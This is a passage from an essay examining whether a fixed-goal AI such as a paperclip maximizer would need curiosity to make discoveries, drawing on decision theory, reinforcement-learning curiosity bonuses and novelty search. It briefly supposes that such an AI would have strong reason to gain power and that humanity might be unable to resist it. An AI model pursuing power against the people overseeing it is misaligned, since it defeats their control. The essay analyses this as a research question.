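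The gain from a test is zero when the same act is best whatever the result. The maximizer should switch to the alloy only if the chance that it works rises above one in three. A weaker test might be positive for 60% of good alloys and 40% of bad ones. A positive result would then raise the chance only from 0.2 to about 0.27, so the maximizer would use the known process either way and the test would be worth nothing.

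Two such tests can be worth something together. If their errors are independent, both tests come back positive 20% of the time, and the chance that the alloy works then rises to 0.36 and its expected output to 108. The pair is therefore worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 paperclips. A planner that valued one test at a time would never run the first, while a curious metallurgist might run it anyway and then want to run another. But the planner can avoid this miscalculation by valuing sequences of tests.

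The proof holds whatever utility measures, so it supports Bostrom's claim that information helps with almost any final goal, at least where gathering it is free and could change the agent's choice. To this extent, any goal gives an agent a reason to act as a curious person would. But the theorem gives no reason to learn things that could never affect a decision, which someone who values knowledge for its own sake may also want to learn.

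### Whether intelligent minds become curious

Yudkowsky and Soares use the value of information to argue that a superintelligence would probably not be curious in the way humans are. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of their book's online supplement, they say that a mind can investigate a question because it estimates that the answer will be useful, without delighting in discovery. They say people overlook this possibility when they assume that a mind must either delight in discovery or never investigate anything. If those were the only options, an intelligent agent without curiosity would give itself some, but they think a superintelligence would most likely investigate based on its estimates of usefulness.

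Yudkowsky and Soares think such a mind would not add a love of discovery to itself, for the reason Häggström gave about changes of goal. The mind would judge the change by the goal it already has, even if it could predict that it would be glad of the change afterwards. They compare the mind to a person offered a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. People open car doors to get somewhere, and the drug would not help them do that. It might even leave them opening and closing the door all day.

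They add that an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation of how useful information is. Human curiosity is older than science and often leads people away from useful knowledge. The mathematics of lightning often bores students, although it is far more useful than a story about Thor. An AI that estimated usefulness directly would study the mathematics anyway.

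This argument shows that an agent that already investigates well has no reason to become curious for its own sake, but it doesn't explain how an agent comes to investigate well. A commenter on Soares's post raised this objection, asking how a mind would reach the level at which it can plan its way to curious behaviour. He thinks powerful AIs will have curiosity drives by default, because such drives help them improve during training. He may well be right about how designers will build AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI might end up with exploratory instincts of its own, and an agent need not keep or endorse a drive it acquired in training.

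Another reader argued that exploration can be spread across many minds. A human has one life and can pass on what she learns only slowly, through words, whereas copies of an AI could pool everything they experience. Each copy could commit to one hypothesis and act on it until it succeeded or was destroyed, and all the copies would learn from the outcome. The population would explore thoroughly, even though no single copy would look curious and most would look fanatical.

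### Boredom and when exploration stops

Boredom, like curiosity, leads people to try new things, because they tire of the familiar. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent that never gets bored can still avoid repeating one thing and missing something better, by using a calculation that decision theorists call the exploration-exploitation trade-off. If an agent has many levers that pay different amounts, and too little time to pull them all, they say it should try some of them, learn how much the payments vary, and then pull the best one until time runs out.

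In one thought experiment, a superintelligence wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It might spend its first million years, and the resources of a whole galaxy, trying every plausible recipe without repeating one. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it would not care. Yudkowsky concludes that evolution gave us boredom as a way of exploring, but that we now want novelty for its own sake, which an efficient maximizer would not.

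Critics answer that the cheesecake eater stops exploring only because, in the example, it runs out of worthwhile recipes. While most of a search space is unexplored, an efficient searcher avoids returning to the same places, which is much the same as getting bored. The critics therefore think almost any goal would give an agent a reason to imitate boredom, and they expect this behavior to last as long as there is plenty left to find.

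A calculation shows how far the two sides agree. Suppose the maximizer can learn about an alloy only by making a batch with it. The known process makes 100 paperclips per batch, and the alloy has one chance in a thousand of making 300 and otherwise makes none. A trial batch yields 0.3 paperclips on average, 99.7 fewer than the known process. If the alloy works, every later batch gains 200, so the expected gain is 0.2 paperclips per later batch. The trial is worthwhile if at least 499 batches would follow it. A maximizer with a billion batches ahead of it should try this alloy and many that are far less promising. One with 400 batches left should not try it, even though there is one chance in a thousand that the alloy would have worked.

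An agent with a long future and an unexplored world will act very curious. It will stop exploring when the expected gain from another trial (the chance of an improvement, multiplied by its size and the time left to use it) is less than the value of the resources the trial would use. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree mainly about how soon that happens. The agent will eventually resemble the cheesecake eater if useful discoveries run out, but it might never stop exploring if each discovery opens up others.

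A fixed-goal AI might stop doing research once it had tried every technology with any chance of helping it. That matters a good deal to whether a universe run by such an AI would be worth anything. It matters much less to the argument from science, because humanity would find the AI no easier to resist after it stopped. The fixed-goal AIs that would do too little science are those with short-lived or modest goals. An AI that wants a thousand paperclips by Friday, for example, has no reason to study crystals, but it also has less reason to overpower anybody.

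### Agents that should refuse free evidence

Good's theorem assumes, among other things, that gathering evidence and thinking about it use no resources. Wheeler, a philosopher, holds that apparent exceptions to the theorem all involve some hidden loss from learning. If the imperfect test of the alloy used metal for 30 paperclips, the maximizer should skip it, because the test is worth only 28. Calculation uses resources too. Twenty tests that each come out positive or negative have more than a million possible combinations of results, and a full calculation must find the best act for every one. Working out whether that calculation is worthwhile also takes calculation, so an agent cannot always do it. Any real agent will therefore need shortcuts, and a built-in drive to explore might be one of them.

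Ahmed and Salow question another assumption, that an agent can always tell what evidence it has received. They imagine a clock with no markings and one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring directions, with the true one in the middle. You can buy either of two bets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the hand is on an odd number, and the other pays a dollar if it is on an even number. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so you bet on even and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand is. Without looking, you would buy neither bet, so you do better not to look.

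You could escape this by noticing that your evidence is centred on 53, but on Ahmed and Salow's account you can't tell exactly which three directions your glance hasn't ruled out. They admit that this claim is controversial. The problem is also smaller for a machine that records its instrument readings exactly, because the record settles what it has observed.

Good also assumed that agents maximize expected utility, and many people don't. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) gives a version of an example devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1,000 to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1,000, a 10% chance of $2,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of $2,000 to an 11% chance of $1,000. No assignment of utilities to these sums makes both preferences maximize expected utility, yet both seem reasonable,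 because only the first choice includes a sure gain.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory under which such preferences can be rational. Her agent starts with the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. An agent that maximizes expected utility uses the probability itself as the weight. A cautious agent might use the square of the probability, so that a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25%.

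This cautious agent would refuse the imperfect test of the alloy even if running it used no paperclips. If it tests and follows the result, it has an 8% chance of making no paperclips, a 74% chance of 100 and an 18% chance of 300. The chance of at least 100 is 0.92, which gets a weight of about 0.846, and the chance of 300 gets a weight of about 0.032. The value of testing is 0.846 × 100 + 0.032 × 200, or about 91, less than the 100 it gets for certain without the test. It can't plan to ignore the result, because a positive one would make it value the alloy at about 144, and the agent would switch. It would still accept the perfect test, which is never wrong, but would give up at most 8 paperclips for it instead of 40.

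In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak attributes such cases to the risk that evidence will mislead. The chance of being guided well always makes up for this risk if an agent maximizes expected utility, but it may not if the agent is cautious. Campbell-Moore and Salow mention that an agent could avoid the problem by making a plan and sticking to it. It could then look at the result and still keep to the known process, so looking would do no harm.

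In these cases, an agent that enjoyed knowing things might run the test that the cautious maximizer refuses. By the cautious agent's standard, running it would be a mistake, so the cases don't clearly show that curiosity is an advantage. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if caution of Buchak's kind is rational, even somebody who cares only about having accurate beliefs should sometimes avoid evidence, because it may make her beliefs less accurate.

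The theorem also assumes exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that, at least on the plausible decision theories they consider, it does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs. A maximizer would have imprecise beliefs if it could only narrow the chance that its odd crystals were useful to between 0.5% and 2%.

### Possibilities the agent has not thought of

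All these calculations begin with a list of possibilities. Pettigrew's *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024) sets out the standard framework, in which the list includes only possibilities the agent already entertains, in as much detail as the agent distinguishes. A maximizer that has considered only whether its crystals are strong or weak can calculate the value of learning which they are. If the crystals also repair their own cracks, but the maximizer has never thought of that, its calculation gives no weight to finding out. Ahmed and Salow note that economists have traced some failures of Good's theorem to failures of imagination.

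The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed a rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, for how an agent should change its beliefs when it becomes aware of a new possibility. The agent gives the new possibility some probability and keeps the probabilities of the old ones in the same proportion. Suppose the maximizer gave the crystals a 0.2 chance of being strong and a 0.8 chance of being weak, then realized that they might repair themselves and gave this a probability of 0.1. The other probabilities become 0.18 and 0.72, so weak is still four times as likely as strong.

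The rule is reasonable when the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones. When it does, keeping the proportions may be wrong, for example if the same discovery also suggests that crystals like these are usually strong. More importantly for curiosity, the rule applies only after the agent has thought of the new possibility. It does not determine how much probability to move to that possibility, or how hard to look for possibilities nobody has thought of yet. In later work, Karni and Vierø let an agent be aware that there may be outcomes it cannot yet describe. Such an agent could include "something else" in its list, but it would still have to decide how likely that was and how much it might be worth.

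Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a simple case in which you notice an odd-looking patch of dirt and have no reason to think it matters. Curiosity might make you dig, and you might find buried treasure. It seems you couldn't have decided to dig by calculation, because you had no treasure in mind.

They reply that an agent could study past cases of this kind, form the general idea of information that proves valuable for reasons nobody could foresee, and deliberately pursue it. It might learn that strange squawking in the bathroom is always worth investigating, that discoloured ground is worth investigating when digging is easy, and that waking up with your hand still attached to your wrist is not worth investigating. The textbook formula adds up the benefits of particular answers, but an agent can also ask how often similar investigations have proved useful, without knowing what it would find.

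Suppose the maximizer's records show that one odd patch in 200 hides something worth an average of 5,000 paperclips. An unexamined odd patch is therefore worth 25 paperclips on average, so the maximizer should dig if digging uses up 10 paperclips' worth of resources, but not if it uses up 40. It can refine the estimate by sorting patches by colour or location. This seems to me a good answer for oddities that turn out to be valuable fairly often.

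It works less well for rare and enormous finds. Suppose that, besides these ordinary finds, one patch in 100,000 hides something worth 10 million paperclips. This raises the average value of a patch from 25 paperclips to 125. But after digging up 1,000 patches, a maximizer would have a 99% chance of having found no such treasure. It would then still value patches at about 25 and would refuse to dig if each dig used up 40. An agent that dug for pleasure would carry on and gain an average of 85 paperclips per patch, or lose 15 per patch if there were no treasures.

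Curiosity for its own sake helps an agent that underestimates the value of unexplored things and hasn't noticed. A fixed-goal maximizer that noticed could raise its estimates. It has some reason to suspect the error, because leaving out unforeseen possibilities usually makes exploring look less valuable than it is, although leaving out unforeseen dangers has the opposite effect. The hard part is deciding how large the correction should be. For that, the maximizer could use all the cases of exploration recorded in human history, which are many more than it could collect itself.

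A defender of the argument from science could say that evolution has already done this. Human curiosity reflects the experience of a vast number of ancestors, which is more than any single agent could collect, so it may contain information about rare payoffs. That would be a good reason to trust curiosity in the bathroom or the woods, but a much weaker one in a laboratory, because studying how a crystal breaks did not help any of those ancestors leave more descendants.

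## Curiosity as a built-in drive in agents with limited means

Evolution made animals curious without requiring them to calculate the value of information. Engineers can do something similar in reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. They can add an intrinsic reward for novelty, surprise or learning to the reward for the task. An agent too limited to calculate the value of information might do much better with this addition. If every real agent is that limited, a defender of the argument from science could say that discovery needs curiosity after all, at least as a drive.

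### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated two things that researchers usually treat as one. The first is the measure by which somebody outside judges how well the agent has done, which they call fitness. The second is the reward from which the agent itself learns. If *h* is everything that happens to the agent in its life, *F*(*h*) its fitness, and *r* a possible reward function, the optimal reward is

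*r*\* = argmax<sub>*r*</sub> E[*F*(*h*) | the agent learns from *r*]

with the expectation taken over the environments the agent might be born into. The definition does not require *r*\* to resemble *F*.

In one experiment, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the corners. When it opens a box that holds food, it has one step to eat the food before it escapes. Only eating raises the agent's fitness. In the harshest version, no food appears until halfway through a life of 20,000 steps, so the agent cannot gain any fitness in the first 10,000 steps.

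Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one normally penalized a hungry agent 0.05 per step, but only 0.01 when a box was half-open, so opening a box reduced the penalty even if the box was empty. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes during the half of their lives without food, and they ate at a nearly steady rate as soon as food appeared at step 10,000. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning about boxes at that point.

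A second experiment shows how easily such a drive can be too strong. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and drinking did not directly increase its fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best food-only reward also penalized thirst. But the penalty helped only within a narrow range, and some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) replaced evolution with a designer whose fixed goal is for a simulated bird to eat as many worms as possible in a small maze of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can plan far ahead, but it notices a worm only when it is on the same square, and its model of the maze doesn't account for which corridors it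 has just found empty.

The researchers gave some birds a bonus for actions they had not taken recently. If a bird last took an action from its current square *c* steps ago, the bonus for taking it again is 1 − 1/*c*. Repeating a move made on the previous step therefore earns nothing, and repeating one made ten steps ago earns 0.9. The best mixture they found gave the bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147.

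| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | 1.7 |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Rewarded for eating and for neglected actions | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms did far worse than one that moved at random, probably because it kept returning to where it had last eaten while the new worm was in another corridor. The designer's only goal was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible, and a bird rewarded mostly for variety ate thousands of times more of them than the bird rewarded only for worms.

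In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could look only a fixed number of moves ahead. With no lookahead, the bonus made no difference. With eight or more moves, which was always enough to reach the worm, no other reward could improve on the designer's own. Between those limits, the bonus helped a lot, sometimes as much as two extra moves of lookahead would have. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits never gains from a reward that differs from its designer's.

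That conjecture offers little reassurance to anyone building a real machine. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), a later paper in the same line of work, points out that all practical agents are limited in computation, memory or data. A superintelligence would be too, and its problems might be proportionally harder.

But the last row of the table suggests that curiosity isn't the only remedy. The agent in that row gets no reward for variety, yet it eats 50% more worms than the curious bird because it remembers which corridors it has checked and so searches systematically. The bird in the first row failed because it combined a plain goal with a bad model, and either a curiosity drive or a better model would have helped.

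A defender of the argument from science can answer that nobody has a good model of an unexplored science. I think this is right, so a paperclip maximizer would need something like the bonus when it studied its odd crystals. But it could follow "try what you have not tried lately" as a working rule without wanting variety, and that rule would send the bird down the same corridors as the desire would. The bird could not adopt such a rule because it had no way to notice that its method was failing. A maximizer that had found two worms in 200,000 steps would have strong reason to look for another method.

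### Rewarding surprise

Sorg and colleagues' bonus requires the agent to know when it was last in the same situation. An agent can easily keep track of this on nine squares, but a robot can't if its camera never records exactly the same image twice. Engineers have therefore rewarded surprise instead. *Solving sparse-reward tasks with Curiosity*, a post by the game-software company Unity, explains a version that Deepak Pathak and colleagues at Berkeley published in 2017. The agent earns a reward for reaching states that surprise it. The designers hope that its search for surprises will also lead it to the distant exit or rare resource that its task requires.

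In its simplest form the agent predicts what it will observe next, and its bonus is the squared distance between the prediction *ŝ* and the actual observation *s*:

bonus = ‖*ŝ* − *s*‖<sup>2</sup>

As a place becomes familiar the predictions improve, the bonus shrinks, and the agent moves on.

The best-known success of this approach came in 2018, when Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI introduced random network distillation. It uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each image into a list of arbitrary numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers for the images the agent has seen. Its error is low for familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones, so the error measures novelty.

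They tested the method on Atari games in which points are rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must climb down ladders and get past a skull to reach a key before scoring. The agent averaged about 8,200 points, compared with about 2,500 for the same learning method without the bonus and about 4,800 for an average human player. Seeking novelty leads an agent to a goal only when the goal lies along the way, and on *Pitfall!*, another game with rare rewards, the agent never scored a point.

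The main weakness of rewarding surprise is that some things stay surprising for ever. Isegoria's blog post *Thoughtful curiosity builds knowledge, and knowledge builds thoughtful curiosity* repeats the writer Janelle Shane's account of a curious program that quickly learns to find its way through a maze, unless one wall has a television showing random images. Once the program finds the television, it stays there, because it can never predict the next image and so keeps being rewarded for surprise while learning nothing. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

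Random network distillation avoids part of the problem. Its second network is trained to match the output of a fixed calculation on the current image rather than predict the next one. If the television shows the same hundred pictures in random order, the agent eventually learns them all and the bonus disappears. Static that never repeats could hold the agent's attention for longer.

A more general remedy is to reward an agent for improving its predictions rather than for its errors. Suppose an agent watches a learnable pattern and a screen of static for three steps each. Its errors are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on the pattern, and 0.9 each time on the static. A bonus equal to the error totals 1.5 for the pattern and 2.7 for the static. A bonus equal to the fall in error totals 0.6 for the pattern and nothing for the static. The *lecture 2 handout* from a series of philosophy lectures at Oxford attributes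 the idea of rewarding improvement to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It adds that a dark room would also bore such an agent, because it offers so little to learn.

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, built curious agents that can get bored. They argue that an agent which only seeks interesting outcomes will fixate on a few of them, because it has no record of having seen them before. Their agents keep such a record, lose interest in outcomes the record already predicts, and receive a reward each time the record improves. In tests, these agents consistently built better models of their surroundings than curious agents that could not get bored.

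A limited agent sometimes does best with the opposite of curiosity, an aversion to what it cannot predict. In a second maze, Sorg and colleagues put a dark room between the bird and the worm. The bird's sensor could not distinguish the two squares inside. When rewarded only for worms, the bird kept entering and leaving the room by the same side, because it expected to come out on the other side some of the time, and it ate 0.0138 worms per step. A bird rewarded for surprise might also have stayed in the room, where its predictions kept failing. The best reward they found heavily penalized places like this and gave a small bonus for actions the bird had rarely tried. With that reward, the bird took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, almost as many as the best possible bird that avoids the room.

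The drive that helps depends on what the agent is bad at. The bird with a poor memory needs to seek variety, while the one with a poor sensor needs to avoid confusion. This makes it hard to argue that discovery requires curiosity as such.

Peterson and Verstynen (2022) argue in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma* that animals should explore purely to learn, without regard to reward. Their agents compare the information and the reward they got from their last action. If the information was worth more, by a margin that represents boredom, they explore to learn as much as possible. Otherwise they pursue reward. In simulated gambling and foraging tasks, this rule matched or beat strategies that explore for the sake of reward, although most of the gains were small. The largest gain came in a task where rewards misleadingly fell for the first 20 steps. The curious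 agents did well because they ignored the falling rewards while they were still learning, and the other strategies did little better than chance.

These comparisons are between simple rules, and none of the competing rules could plan ahead and work out how long a bad start might last. The curious rule also needs a common scale for information and reward. Peterson and Verstynen get one by assuming that the two are equally important for survival, which may be roughly true for an animal. A designer who wants worms or paperclips would have to set the relative value of information and reward, as Singh and colleagues did by searching.

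### Whether powerful minds would have the drive by default

A commenter on Soares's essay expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives and thinks designers would have to make quite a big effort to leave them out. Such a drive gives a young system more signals to learn from and lets it improve by playing freely.

The writer Gwern Branwen made the point that copies of an AI could pool their experience in a comment on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He treats curiosity as one more ability that training will produce if and only if it is useful enough. It is useful to a creature that lives in changing surroundings, can remember what it finds, and lives long enough for the benefits of learning to outweigh the effort. A kitten has to play to learn what an adult cat knows, but a robot cat could start with a copy of an adult's brain. Gwern adds that even occasional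 random actions, the crudest form of exploration, work surprisingly well for artificial agents, and that AIs can learn from the enormous record of human experiments and mistakes.

Even many copies of an agent exploring at random can fail to find a reward that requires a long sequence of correct moves. Suppose a reward comes only after ten correct moves in a row, with four options each time, and any mistake ends the attempt. A random player succeeds about once in a million attempts, so a million copies would probably find the reward within a few tries each. If the reward takes twenty correct moves, the chance is about one in a trillion, and the million copies would need about a million attempts each. An agent that gets a bonus for every new step can extend its sequence one move at a time. If it remembers what it has learned, it needs about four attempts per move, or about 80 in all. *Montezuma's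 Revenge* was hard for earlier agents for roughly this reason.

Gwern's better answer is that an AI need not start from nothing. A system that has watched people play the game already knows about the key. Language models start with most of what people have written down, which they learned without any reward for curiosity. The commenter's argument is strongest for an agent that learns everything from its own trials, as the Atari players did, but companies don't build their leading systems that way.

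Recent work on language-model agents suggests that each side is partly right. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), Jiang and colleagues observe that language models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning often explore too little. Their method gives a model several attempts at the same task and counts the reward over all of them, so exploring in one attempt can raise the total by improving later attempts. Agents trained this way explored more and did better in games such as Minesweeper. They learned to explore entirely from rewards for the task.

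Others still prefer an exploration bonus. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), Li and colleagues study models trained on human ratings. They found that existing bonuses, combined with the usual penalty for straying from the original model, steered training back towards answers that model was already likely to give, and they propose a corrected bonus. Language models evidently do not always explore enough without help, though a better-designed test of the original goal can also provide that help.

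Gwern's *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents* (2023) makes a related proposal to begin every training episode with a fixed period in which all rewards are zero. Robots already have such a period while they wait for their first task, and they could use it to test themselves. In Singh and colleagues' barren world, agents rewarded only for eating gained nothing from the first 10,000 steps because each had only one life to learn in. An agent trained over thousands of such lives could learn to try the boxes early, because lives that began that way would end with more food. It would appear to be playing, even though it had never been rewarded for play.

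I still expect many powerful AIs to be trained with a curiosity bonus, because designers use whatever works and a bonus is easy to write. But that convenience is no reason to think that an AI trained without one, on human records and repeated attempts, would be unable to investigate. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to chess, where a player can protect her pawns when it helps her win without being attached to them, and will probably play better without the attachment.

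### A useful drive and the orthogonality thesis

The evidence for curiosity drives does not count against the orthogonality thesis. In every experiment, the designer fixed a goal and then looked for the drive that served it best. The formula for the neglected-action bonus does not include worms, so a designer who wanted paperclips could use the same one. Sorg and colleagues varied the maze but not the goal, and found that even the finer details of the reward carried over to a different maze. With the reward tuned for the dark room, the bird ate 0.0782 worms per step in a maze with a strong wind, compared with 0.0806 for a reward tuned to the wind and 0.0335 for a reward based on worms alone.

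But a drive makes the agent's reward different from the designer's goal, and the difference can matter once the agent's limits are gone. Suppose the forgetful bird acquires eyes that can see every worm. The bonus that saved it from starving still has almost seven times the weight of eating, so the bird may pass up a worm to visit a corridor it has neglected. Burda and colleagues saw something similar in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it began jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suggested that dangerous moments attracted the agent because they are hard to reach and had therefore stayed novel.

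A designer could reduce the curiosity bonus as the agent improved, and an agent that understood the bonus as a training aid might ignore it. Otherwise the drive could persist as a final goal. An AI built to make paperclips would then want both paperclips and new experiences, in some fixed proportion. It would still be a fixed-goal AI with strong reason to gain power, and it would use some of that power to run experiments that produced no paperclips.

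## Whether aiming at a set target hinders discovery

An agent with a curiosity bonus is still rewarded for doing its task. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman think that for ambitious tasks it can be better to stop rewarding progress. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they describe achievement as a search. A painter, for example, searches all possible images for a masterpiece. They argue that the usual practice of judging each attempt by how close it comes to the goal misleads anyone looking for a great discovery, because the steps that lead to it, which they call stepping stones, rarely resemble it.

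Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive when following the measure of progress leads in the wrong direction. A Chinese finger trap is a simple example. Pulling your fingers apart tightens the tube, so to free them you first have to push them together, which looks like moving away from the goal. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they add that the more ambitious the goal, the less the measure helps.

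A fixed-goal AI always has a target. If having a target makes an agent worse at ambitious research, a defender of the argument from science could argue that the AI would be at a disadvantage without having to show that it cannot judge theories or problems.

### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley tested their idea with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. Normally the program copies the candidates closest to the goal, as measured by a score called fitness. Novelty search instead copies those most different from earlier candidates.

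1. The programmer decides what counts as a candidate's behaviour. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the place where it stopped.
2. The program runs each candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It scores the candidate by how far its behaviour lies from the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the behaviour goes into the archive.
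5. The program breeds from the highest scorers and starts again.

If *x* is the new behaviour, μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>*k*</sub> are the *k* recorded behaviours nearest to it, and dist is the distance between two behaviours, the novelty score is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> dist(*x*, μ<sub>*i*</sub>)

For the maze robots, dist was the ordinary distance squared. Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 units along a corridor, and *k* is 2. A robot that stops at 2.5 is half a unit from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.25. One that stops at 7 is 4 and 5 units away, so it scores (16 + 25)/2 = 20.5 and has many descendants.

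Each robot had six sensors for nearby walls, a rough compass pointing to the goal, and a small neural network that steered it. Evolution could add connections to the networks, so simple behaviours tended to come before complicated ones. Lehman and Stanley ran the same algorithm with each of three scores: novelty, closeness to the goal at the end of the run, and a random number. In the hard maze, a robot had to move well away from the goal before reaching it.

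| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random, because the population collected in dead ends near the goal. In the medium maze, this method always succeeded eventually, but it needed about 56,000 trials on average, compared with about 18,000 for novelty search.

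They also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, which had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, the best controllers averaged 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres when scored on distance travelled. A distance score favours robots that fall a long way forward, and learning to fall farther doesn't lead to walking. A novelty score also rewards falling at first, but once the population has used up the ways of falling, a robot has to stay upright to do anything new.

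### How far the maze results extend

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), which builds on this work, describes both mazes as deceptive by design. The mazes therefore show that deceptive problems exist, but not how common they are. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) used a series of mazes, and searching directly for the goal worked fairly well in the easiest. In the most deceptive maze, it failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48 and a related method that rewards unexpected behaviour succeeded in 67. The walking robot is better evidence for a general claim because its task was not designed to be deceptive, but novelty search had a smaller advantage there.

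The last row of the table shows a second limit. With two walls gone, a robot could score highly by wandering into empty space in a slightly new direction, without learning anything about the maze. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) cites several studies in which novelty search did poorly because the space of behaviours was vast or included features irrelevant to the task. As a remedy, it adds a score for performance on the task.

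The size of the search space alone does not explain these failures. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its position at 200 moments instead of one, novelty search solved the enclosed maze as easily as before. Novelty search fails when it is easy to be different in ways that don't matter, as it often is in research. For example, the paperclip maximizer could break wire under different coloured lights or on different days of the week, and each experiment would be new.

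In novelty search, someone also has to decide which differences matter. Lehman and Stanley described robots by where they stopped because they wanted a robot that could reach a certain place. When they instead described robots by their distance from the goal, robots at opposite ends of the maze could count as alike, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that this kind of exploration depends on the beliefs of whoever chooses the description.

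When a search has no set objective, people often still choose among the results. Woolley and Stanley's *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* cites discoveries made without a set objective on Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures, but the visitors decide which pictures have offspring. Even in the maze, the program has to check each robot against the goal to know when to stop.

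Machines can do some of the picking, as when OMNI used a language model to judge which tasks were interesting. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that searches data for findings that would greatly change a language model's beliefs. About two-thirds of the findings it marked as surprising also surprised people. But a surprising result may be useless, and a useful one may go unnoticed. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a search can't find a property that its evaluator ignores. If the maximizer tested its crystals only for strength, it would throw away weak ones that repaired their own cracks. Measuring many properties of each crystal and keeping the records could reduce this risk.

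### A goal is different from a measure of progress

Like the designer who got a simulated bird to eat more worms by rewarding it for variety, Lehman and Stanley had a goal throughout. They wanted robots that could reach the end of a maze. Their paper ends with the advice that "to achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them", but they abandoned only a way of scoring attempts. A paperclip maximizer that learned of their results could do the same in problems that look deceptive, because it would expect to make more paperclips that way. Deutsch's objection that such a machine could not criticize its own aims is a separate issue.

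Targets can also be part of the remedy. Boldi and Ding (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, split one objective into many sub-objectives and selected candidates that did well on different ones. On deceptive problems, this beat a well-known method for maintaining variety, but that method explored better on non-deceptive ones.

Hassoon and Dredze (2026), in *Capability-Gated Planning*, found a similar weakness in systems that choose experiments by how much information each will soon yield per unit of cost. Such a system never builds an instrument, because an instrument reveals nothing until it is used. For example, the maximizer might think there is a 50% chance that its crystals repair themselves. A crude test gives the right answer 55% of the time and costs 1. If the errors are independent, the maximizer will need about 225 tests on average to become 99% sure. It could instead build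 a microscope in three stages that cost 10 each, then settle the question with one look that costs 1, for a total of 31. But if it counts only the information it can get within two steps, it assigns no value to the first stage and keeps repeating the crude test.

Looking further ahead solves this case, but Hassoon and Dredze prove that however many steps ahead the planner is set to look, some problem requires a longer chain of construction and defeats it. Their own planner starts from the question it has to answer and estimates the cost of every missing instrument on the way. It succeeds by following the goal more closely. They say they constructed their cases to expose the weakness of looking a fixed number of steps ahead, and have not shown that such chains are common in real science.

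The calculation also depends on the maximizer knowing what the microscope will be good for. Stanley and Lehman are most persuasive about cases where nobody could have foreseen the use, and the best evidence on those cases comes from the history of science.

### Useless knowledge

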